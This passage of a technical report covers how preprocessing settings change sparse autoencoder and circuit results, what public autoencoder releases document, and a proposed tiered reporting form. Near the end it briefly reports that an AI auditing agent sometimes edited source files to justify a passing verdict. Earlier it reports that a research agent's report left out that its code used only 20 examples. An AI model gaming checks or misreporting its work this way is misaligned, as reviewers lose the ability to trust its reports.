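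The GPT-2 experiments with different training texts come close to this design. In *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, the overlap between two seeds trained on the same text was 55% for OpenWebText and 56% for TinyStories, while the overlap between the two texts was 15%. Seed noise is unlikely to explain a gap of about 40 points, although there was only one pair of seeds for each text. The 29% overlap between the Pile and RedPajama is harder to judge because neither has a seed comparison.

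Word frequency had a much smaller effect on circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted three circuits for each frequency range and compared the overlap within and between ranges:

| Model | Same range | Different ranges | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 (0.023 to 0.042) |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 (0.024 to 0.041) |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 (0.010 to 0.022) |
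| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 (0.003 to 0.023) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 (0.008 to 0.030) |

In the largest model, circuits from different ranges overlap by 37%, and circuits from the same range overlap by 38%. This gap is real but very small in all five models. With only one circuit per range, there would be no same-range figure for comparison, and the 37% overlap would look like strong evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently. The researchers calculate that detecting gaps of this size reliably takes two to five circuits per range.

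### Traps in the comparison

The comparison can go wrong if the runs share a seed. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Other researchers had matched features between the autoencoders for neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably contributed to their success. The safest design is to give every run its own seed. A researcher can also use each seed once under each setting, but then has to analyse the runs that share a seed as pairs.

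A setting can also change how much results vary between runs. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, removing PC1 made the most important features of the affected models recur far more often between runs. In the addition experiments by Fu and colleagues, models that used several tokens per number learned similar features with both seeds, while models with single-token numbers did not. Averaging the A–A and B–B overlaps would hide such a change, so the results should include both.

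Features whose directions match across seeds may still affect the model differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs also have the same effect on the model's output when removed. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose between layers 6 and 11, so pairs that meet the same cosine cutoff can be more likely to share an effect at some layers than at others.

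### What has to be repeated

The runs a researcher needs to repeat depend on what the choice changes. A scoring convention changes nothing except the number. When Delisle and Tan scored one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries on raw and on rescaled activations, the dictionary was the same both times, so no seed could explain the difference. (Seeds still matter if the question is which of two training methods gets the better score.)

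Context length and training text change the autoencoder, so a fair test needs several autoencoders per setting. They can all use the same language model, which keeps the amount of compute manageable.

A tokenizer can change what the language model learns, so the different arithmetic circuits found in Llama and Gemma may both be accurate, and there is little reason to expect the two models to share one. But attributing the difference to the tokenizer would require training several models with each tokenizer. Even TokSuite has only one main model per tokenizer, so it can't show how much two models with the same tokenizer would differ.

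Repeating a test on other data takes less compute than retraining the model, but it only shows whether the result depends on the data. Yang and colleagues measured what share of words models rebuild from spelled-out text on four sets of questions. The highest scores ranged from 95.7% to 96.8% for Gemma, from 51.1% to 55.4% for Qwen and from 55.9% to 71.2% for Llama. Gemma's lead doesn't depend on which of the four sets is used, but whether another training run of Gemma would have the same lead is unknown.

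### Does there have to be one right answer?

Researchers disagree about how much this variation matters. Paulo and Belrose think of a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a list of the features a model really uses. If there are many good ways to divide up the same activations, two dictionaries will naturally differ, and each should be judged by whether it is useful. Evidence of usefulness includes features that predict behaviour on new text, edits that have the expected effect, and circuits that work on prompts the researchers didn't use to find them.

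Bayat Makou and colleagues make a similar case for circuits. They found that the extra edges from one frequency range helped almost as much on the others. A small advantage on the original range remained, but it was reliable only when the ablation replaced activations with values from another prompt, rather than with zero or an average.

Mahale wants a circuit that a company submits to a regulator to be more than useful. To count as evidence, the results should agree across equally reasonable settings, not just look good in one analysis.

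Méloux and colleagues also ask for stability, but they separate two reasons why a circuit might change. Several circuits may fit the data, however much there is, which they call *non-identifiability*. Or the estimate may be noisy, in which case more prompts or a better method could help. Their results are consistent with both explanations. The two circuits with three edges in common could both be valid, but each disagreed with the model on about a fifth of prompts, so they could also both be poor approximations.

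The non-uniqueness objection is a good reply to someone who treats every difference between two circuits as a contradiction, but unless someone has checked that the alternatives are interchangeable, it could excuse any disagreement. Bayat Makou and colleagues did check, and confirmed that their method could detect separate mechanisms where these existed. Mahale also checked, and concluded from a near-zero kappa that the GPT-2 circuits aren't interchangeable, although kappa was near zero even for circuits from the same frequency range in the larger Pythia models.

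Judging results by their usefulness doesn't remove the need to vary preprocessing either. Some edits between "is" and "are" worked in GPT-2 only after Delisle and Tan excluded features aligned with PC1. The autoencoders trained on chat text and on the Pile may both divide up the activations in legitimate ways, but the one trained on chat text is plainly better for studying refusal.

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers make different claims, which need different evidence. A researcher who claims that editing a feature makes the model refuse less often needs to test the edit, but doesn't need to find the same feature in another dictionary. A researcher who claims that the model refuses because of that feature needs to show that the explanation holds across other seeds and other reasonable training texts. If the individual feature doesn't recur but its subspace does, the claim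 should be about the subspace. For circuits, the claim may have to be about the algorithm rather than the list of edges.

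## What an adequate report would contain

Researchers need to know what a setting was before they can measure how much it matters. The large public releases of autoencoders are a good place to check how often papers report their settings, because these releases are meant for others to reuse.

### What the large releases state

Among four large releases, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes its training data most completely. It names the text (SlimPajama, a public collection) and describes how the text was cut into passages, where BOS tokens were placed, and which activations were left out. In the table, "not given" means that the setting is missing from the paper's description of how the autoencoders were trained and scored.

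| | OpenAI, 2024 | Gemma Scope, 2024 | Llama Scope, 2024 | Qwen-Scope, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | not given | private, same mix as for the first Gemma | SlimPajama | private |
| Deduplication | not given | not given | not given, but SlimPajama is a deduplicated collection | not given |
| Training passages | 64 tokens | not given | one document each, up to 1,024 tokens | not given |
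| BOS token in the input | not given | not given | one per document | not given |
| Activations left out | none mentioned | BOS, end markers, padding | beginning and end markers | those with very large norms, no cutoff |
| Normalization | each token separately | one number for all tokens | one number for all tokens | not given |
| Scoring data | not given | 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens | 50 million held-out tokens | not given |

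All four papers name the language models they study, so readers can identify the tokenizer of any model that the public can download. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a successor to Gemma Scope, in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* has a section on training procedure and hyperparameters, but *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the training text is again proprietary.

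A stated setting can still be ambiguous. He et al. write that they normalize each input "to have a 2-norm of $\sqrt{D}$", where $D$ is the number of dimensions, which gives a length of 64 for Llama 3.1 8B. Their formula divides 64 by the average length and multiplies all activations by the result, so an unusually large activation stays unusually large relative to the others. A reader who saw only the quoted description could easily think that every token's activation ends up with length 64, much like in OpenAI's recipe.

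Their score for explained variance also differs from the usual one. As they write it, it is

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\|x\|_2^2},$$

with no average subtracted in the denominator. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100, their average has a squared length of 300, and the reconstruction error is 20. The usual formula divides 20 by 100 and gives 80% of variance explained. This one divides 20 by 400 and gives 95%. Joseph Bloom and Sam Marks had a smaller disagreement over GPT-2 that probably had the same cause. At least here the formula is in the paper, so a reader can spot the difference.

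He and colleagues also compare their release with three others in a table. It has rows for the text, the layers, the number of features and the activation function, but none for passage length, excluded tokens or normalization. They report all three for their own autoencoders, but someone using the table to choose a release would not learn that the releases differ in these ways.

Some authors also test or explain their settings. Lieberum and colleagues compared 32-bit with 16-bit arithmetic and found a negligible difference. They also measured the rise in next-token loss on separate parts of the Pile. It was smallest on mathematics problems and largest on Europarl, a multilingual collection, probably because the training text was mostly English. For a few autoencoders trained on a chat model, they explained in one sentence that they dropped the tokens that open the user's turn because these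 tokens have much larger norms and are the same in every document.

Libraries such as SAELens automatically save a run's settings to a file, but the file describes only that run. Researchers still have to explain why they chose those settings, what else they tried, and which text and positions they used for scoring.

### What happens when someone runs the code

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability research holds up when somebody reruns it. They collected 30 projects, ten of which were published human work with public code. An AI research agent had produced the other 20, of which ten were replications of known results and ten addressed open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm.

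A second AI agent then audited each project. It ran the code, tried to reproduce the results without access to the report, and checked whether the findings held for a new model or new data. It recorded its verdicts on a pass-or-fail checklist. The researchers ran each audit three times and counted an item as failed if it failed in any run. For comparison, one of three human experts, who had all co-written the paper, completed the same checklist for each project.

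More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence problem, such as a conclusion that didn't match the results. The auditing agent found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts found, plus 51 that they missed. It agreed with the experts far less often when it wasn't allowed to run the code.

The 90% figure sounds worse than it is. The reproducibility items count repeated code and any code block that stops with an error, even though the research agent often fixed such errors in the next block. One bad audit out of three was enough for a failure. The sample also included only ten human projects, so the figure is a poor estimate for published work, and it doesn't mean that 90% of findings are wrong.

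In one of the failures, the research agent had to find a circuit for completing three-letter acronyms. It reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's outputs and the model's, but the audit got 0.72. The agent's code had used only the first 20 examples, which its report didn't mention and the human expert who reviewed the project didn't notice. The omission made the result look worse, so it can't have been an attempt to impress anyone, but a reader of the report had no way to know about it.

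The human projects had gaps too. One repository had no code for the probing experiments and attack tests described in its paper, and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open. Four of the ten human projects and all 20 of the agent's projects gave no adequate measure of uncertainty for their main results.

According to Bai and colleagues, the checklists of leading machine-learning conferences cover statistical significance, the reproducibility of the main results and broader impact. Their own checklist also requires authors to justify every key design choice. This is useful, but justifying a choice doesn't test how it affects the results. "We used 128 tokens to save memory" is a good reason for a setting, but readers couldn't have learned from it that Bloom's autoencoders break down on longer passages.

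### Two proposals

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for review to continue after publication. It starts from a case where two peer-reviewed studies gave competing explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made direct comparison impossible.

Their main proposal is a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and small corrections at any time. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and revise them as the field learns more. Software would track which assumptions each claim depends on and warn everyone following a claim if one of its assumptions turned out to be false. This could have helped users of Bloom's GPT-2 autoencoders, whose 128-token limit became known only through a comment thread.

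Lan and colleagues leave the detailed guidelines to the community. They come closest to addressing preprocessing when they suggest that experiments that copy activations between prompts should use several kinds of prompt and record how the outcome varies. As a precedent, they cite MIAME, a 2001 biology standard for the minimum information a paper should give about a microarray experiment. They warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigor and acknowledge that their platform doesn't yet have the active users it would need.

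Mahale proposes something narrower and stricter, for circuits that a company submits to a regulator as evidence. The protocol has five steps:

1. List every analysis setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option.
2. Publish a fixed program, not a language model, that turns each circuit into a claim.
3. Run the combinations, and calculate the flip rate and the share that lead to the most common claim.
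4. Accept the claim if that share is large enough.
5. Report both figures, along with how many combinations failed under each option and how the results change within groups, such as circuits of equal size.

The fourth step uses a tolerance $\alpha$ that the regulator would choose in advance. If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations lead to claim $c$, the evidence passes when

$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N} \ge 1-\alpha .$$

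With 100 combinations and a tolerance of 10%, at least 90 have to lead to the same claim. The GPT-2 circuits, at 41%, failed even with a tolerance of 20%.

With this rule, a regulator doesn't have to decide which ablation method or metric is correct. But it is more lenient than it looks. If 80% of combinations lead to one claim, two analysts who pick their settings at random will still disagree 32% to 36% of the time, depending on how the other 20% are divided. If the rule allowed only 5% of combinations to lead to other claims, they would disagree about 10% of the time, which is closer to what people expect from an audit.

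The rule also ignores combinations that produce no circuit. In Mahale's study, 7,561 of the 15,840 combinations produced a circuit, and 3,107 of those led to the most common claim. That is 41% of the combinations that produced a circuit, but 20% of all combinations. The fifth step makes the failures visible, but they don't affect whether the claim passes. As written, the rule also tests whether at least one claim is common enough, when it should test the claim the company submits.

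A company could also try to pass by making its claim vaguer. "The circuit is somewhere in the model" would have a share of 100%. But this doesn't always work, because Mahale's vaguest version had only two possible claims and the more common one reached only 73%.

### A report in three tiers

Neither proposal specifies which preprocessing settings an autoencoder paper should report. The three-tier form below is new and combines the two proposals with the documented cases. The first tier is the facts that every paper should state. The second is a short list of settings that authors should vary, because at least one documented case shows that they can change a result. The third is a full multiverse analysis, for claims that a safety or legal decision depends on.

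Most of the first tier costs nothing, because the authors already know the answers:

| Field | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model and tokenizer | exact model version; for numbers, how many digits per token and from which end; any filter on test words | commas that changed the chunking raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on addition from 76% to 98% |
| Special tokens | whether the input has a BOS token, and whether its activation is kept | in Llama, the two ways of "removing BOS" left PC1 with 3% or 91% of the variance |
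| Text | name, version, amount, deduplication, and how activations were sampled | an autoencoder trained on web text needed over 32 features to match one from a chat-trained autoencoder |
| Passages | maximum length, and whether documents are joined or kept separate | GPT-2 autoencoders broke down after position 128 |
| Excluded activations | the rule, any cutoff, and the share of tokens removed | readers can't tell which tokens are safe to reconstruct with Qwen-Scope |
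| Normalization | the formula, and whether users must apply it themselves | an L1 penalty can be 48 times too weak under another common convention |
| Scoring | text, passage length, positions and the exact formula | Qwen-2.5-7B's autoencoder explained 99.96% of the variance but missed a third of it outside PC1 |
| Example texts | how much context each snippet keeps | more than a third of features in one collection failed on their own shortened examples |
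| Repeated runs | number of seeds, and whether runs shared a seed | all Gemma Scope autoencoders started from the same seed, which could make features look easier to match |
| Circuit tests | what was replaced, with what, over which prompts, and the order of calculation | one GPT-2 circuit scored 87% or well over 100%, depending on the test |

Deduplication has the weakest evidence of any entry in the table. No direct comparison shows that it changes autoencoder features, so authors should report it but don't yet need to vary it. Tokenization plainly matters, but varying it means training another language model. Authors who can't do that should limit their conclusions to models that split text in a similar way, or check one existing model that splits it differently.

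The second tier is for settings that a researcher can change at reasonable cost:

| Setting | Smallest useful test | New training or search? |
|---|---|---|
| passage length in scoring | plot error and L0 by position, on passages several times the training length | no |
| outlier tokens in scoring | score with and without them, and outside PC1 | no |
| passage length in training | one longer setting | yes |
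| training text | one other collection, close to the subject of the claim | yes |
| excluded tokens | train with and without them | yes |
| normalization | one number for all tokens, and each token separately | yes |
| ablation method and reference prompts | two of each, in all four combinations | yes |
| metric for choosing a circuit | two metrics | no, if the search results were saved |

Researchers should test ablation methods and reference prompts together because, in Mahale's study, their interaction accounted for most of the variation in circuit size. For the other settings, changing one at a time and running several seeds for each version is a reasonable start.

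Authors can skip a test if their claim doesn't depend on the setting. For example, they have little reason to test the effect of PC1 if they only use autoencoder features to classify text, but they should always test it if they rank features by importance.

Mahale's protocol is a good basis for the third tier, with three changes. Combinations that produce no result should count in the total, the submitted claim should be the one that meets the threshold, and the regulator should consider pairs of analysts when setting that threshold. If the claim is about features, the grid should also include the preprocessing settings in the second tier.

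### The form filled in for GPT-2 small

The GPT-2 autoencoder from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* makes a useful example because Delisle and Tan have already tried many variations. Here is the first tier, filled in from the paper:

| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Model and tokenizer | GPT-2 small, with its own BPE tokenizer |
| Location | residual stream, middle of the network |
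| Special tokens | GPT-2's tokenizer doesn't normally add a BOS token |
| Text | 5 million tokens of WikiText-103; deduplication not mentioned in the setup |
| Passages | one document per passage; maximum length not in the main setup |
| Excluded activations | padding only, so the first position stays in |
| Normalization | none mentioned |
| Autoencoder | TopK, 3,072 features, 64 active per token |
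| Training | 20,000 steps of 4,096 activations |
| Scoring | held-out text; FVU 0.004 in total and 0.141 outside PC1 |
| Repeated runs | several seeds; 47% of all features recur, but only 6% of the 50 most important |

The completed form lists 20,000 training steps of 4,096 activations each, or about 82 million training examples, but only 5 million tokens of text. The autoencoder must therefore have seen each activation about 16 times on average. A paper that reported only "82 million training activations" would make the data seem much more varied than it was.

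The second tier is partly done, because Delisle and Tan have varied the normalization, the exclusion of outlier tokens and the positions used to rank features. They also tried starting one feature along PC1 and letting it change during training. That raised the share of recurring top features from 5.5% to 68%, but it also raised FVU outside PC1 from 0.149 to 0.165. Training on a different text and with a different passage length remains to be done.

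Suppose researchers train autoencoders from scratch, starting with one configuration and changing four settings one at a time: text, passage length, excluded tokens and normalization. That makes five configurations, or 20 autoencoders with four seeds each. For the third tier, suppose each setting has three options and the researchers run every combination. That makes $3^4 = 81$ configurations, or 324 autoencoders.

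This autoencoder has about 4.7 million weights. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per example, so one run needs

$$6 \times 4.7\ \text{million} \times 82\ \text{million} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{15}$$

operations. On a processor that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second, the arithmetic takes 23 seconds.

| Tier | Autoencoders to train | Extra runs | Training arithmetic |
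|---|---|---|---|
| 1: state | 1 | 0 | 23 seconds |
| 2: vary | 20 | 19 | 8 minutes |
| 3: full multiverse | 324 | 323 | about 2 hours |

Collecting activations, loading data and scoring would add to this, perhaps by more than the training itself takes. A full multiverse analysis of a small GPT-2 autoencoder would still take only an afternoon or a few days.

### Cost in larger models

The same plan would be much harder for a modern release. Lieberum and colleagues needed 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations for an autoencoder with 131,000 features on eight Google TPU chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day. On the same chips, 20 runs would take about 20 days, and 324 would take about 11 months.

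Eight billion activations from one place in Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes of storage. Researchers can reuse stored activations to test a new normalization rule, or a new exclusion rule if they saved the tokens they might want to exclude. They have to run the language model again to test a new text or passage length. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that rerunning the model usually costs at least ten times as much as keeping the data on disk for 10 to 100 days.

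Repeating an entire release this way would take too much compute. Gemma Scope used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute, so 20 copies would take more than four times what GPT-3 took. It makes more sense to test one small autoencoder at two or three layers that differ in how much PC1 dominates, since an effect that is severe in the middle of a network can disappear near the end. The two scoring tests need no training, so there is little excuse for leaving them out of any release.

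For circuits, Mahale says that measuring the flip rate takes little compute compared with the searches that produce the circuits. That is true of the calculation itself, but somebody has to run the searches first, and the GPT-2 study needed 1,320 of them. For a model hundreds of times larger, running that many searches could take a lot of compute, which is reasonable only if an important decision depends on the answer.

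### Long reports and published code

The first tier fits in one table of about ten lines, which can replace sentences now scattered through a paper and its appendices. The results of the second tier fit in another. Without such a table, the reader has to look through the code, which can be slow. Experts who reviewed human-written projects for Bai and colleagues spent an average of 3.35 hours on each.

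Publishing complete code doesn't remove the need for a report. The code contains the instruction to use the first 20 examples, but a reader has to know to look for it. Some settings may come from library defaults, which can change between versions. The code also doesn't show what would have happened with another reasonable setting, so it can't substitute for the second tier.

The AI auditing agent needed about an hour for a human-written project, so journals could soon run such checks on every submission. But the agent worked best when it could compare the code with a clear statement of what the authors meant to do. In early runs, it also sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access.

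### Shared defaults and favourable settings

A simpler solution would be for everyone to use the same settings. This would make scores easier to compare, but it could hide a shared error. Several groups measured the rise in loss against zeroed activations, the baseline that Gao and colleagues criticized. Their scores were comparable, but all of them made the results look better than they were. A rule to discard the first position would have a similar problem, because it works for Llama but not for Qwen.

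Standard settings are still worth having, as long as authors also report at least one result with different ones. Even a large multiverse analysis can omit a relevant method. Mahale tested thousands of combinations but took the ablation methods from one software library, which lacks a published method called optimal ablation. The analysis therefore does not show whether that method would have led to the same claim.

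Authors could also choose settings that favour their conclusion. Someone who wants GPT-2's most important features to look stable could declare a list of versions that all leave out the first position when ranking features. They would truthfully report that about 70% of the top features recur, and a reader might never learn that the figure is 5.5% with that position included.

Mahale guarded against some of this by publishing a timestamped plan before the main runs and logging every departure from it, including whether each decision came before or after the relevant result. These practices make it hard to drop an inconvenient setting later, but they don't stop an author from omitting it from the start.

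Citing a source for every option helps, because a critic can then point to a published setting that is missing. This is probably enough for ordinary papers if the code lets the critic add the setting and run it. When a company submits evidence about its own model, someone with no stake in the result should choose at least some of the settings, and the company should commit to its claim before learning which ones.
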